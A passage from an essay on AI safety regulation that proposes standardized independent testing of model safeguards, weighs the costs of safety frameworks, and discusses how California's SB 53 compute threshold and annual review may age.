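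Testing the safeguards directly would be more practical. Independent testers could try to get dangerous help from models under different frameworks, using the same methods and amount of time for each. This would show which safeguards are harder to defeat, much as crash tests show which cars protect a dummy. Evidence from actual use would still have to confirm that the results matter outside the laboratory, as Farmer's study of head-on collisions did for the crash ratings.

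The costs are uncertain too. Writing a framework and reporting incidents are cheap for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while delaying a model for months could be very expensive. Few of the current rules can force such a delay, so they probably cost little, but they may not prevent much harm for the same reason.

It is too early to judge whether the standards will last, although some parts already look fragile. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover them until lawmakers change the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, whereas standards bodies commonly review their standards every five years. But a yearly review may still be slow if AI systems begin to automate AI research, which Singer and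 colleagues think California needs to prepare for.
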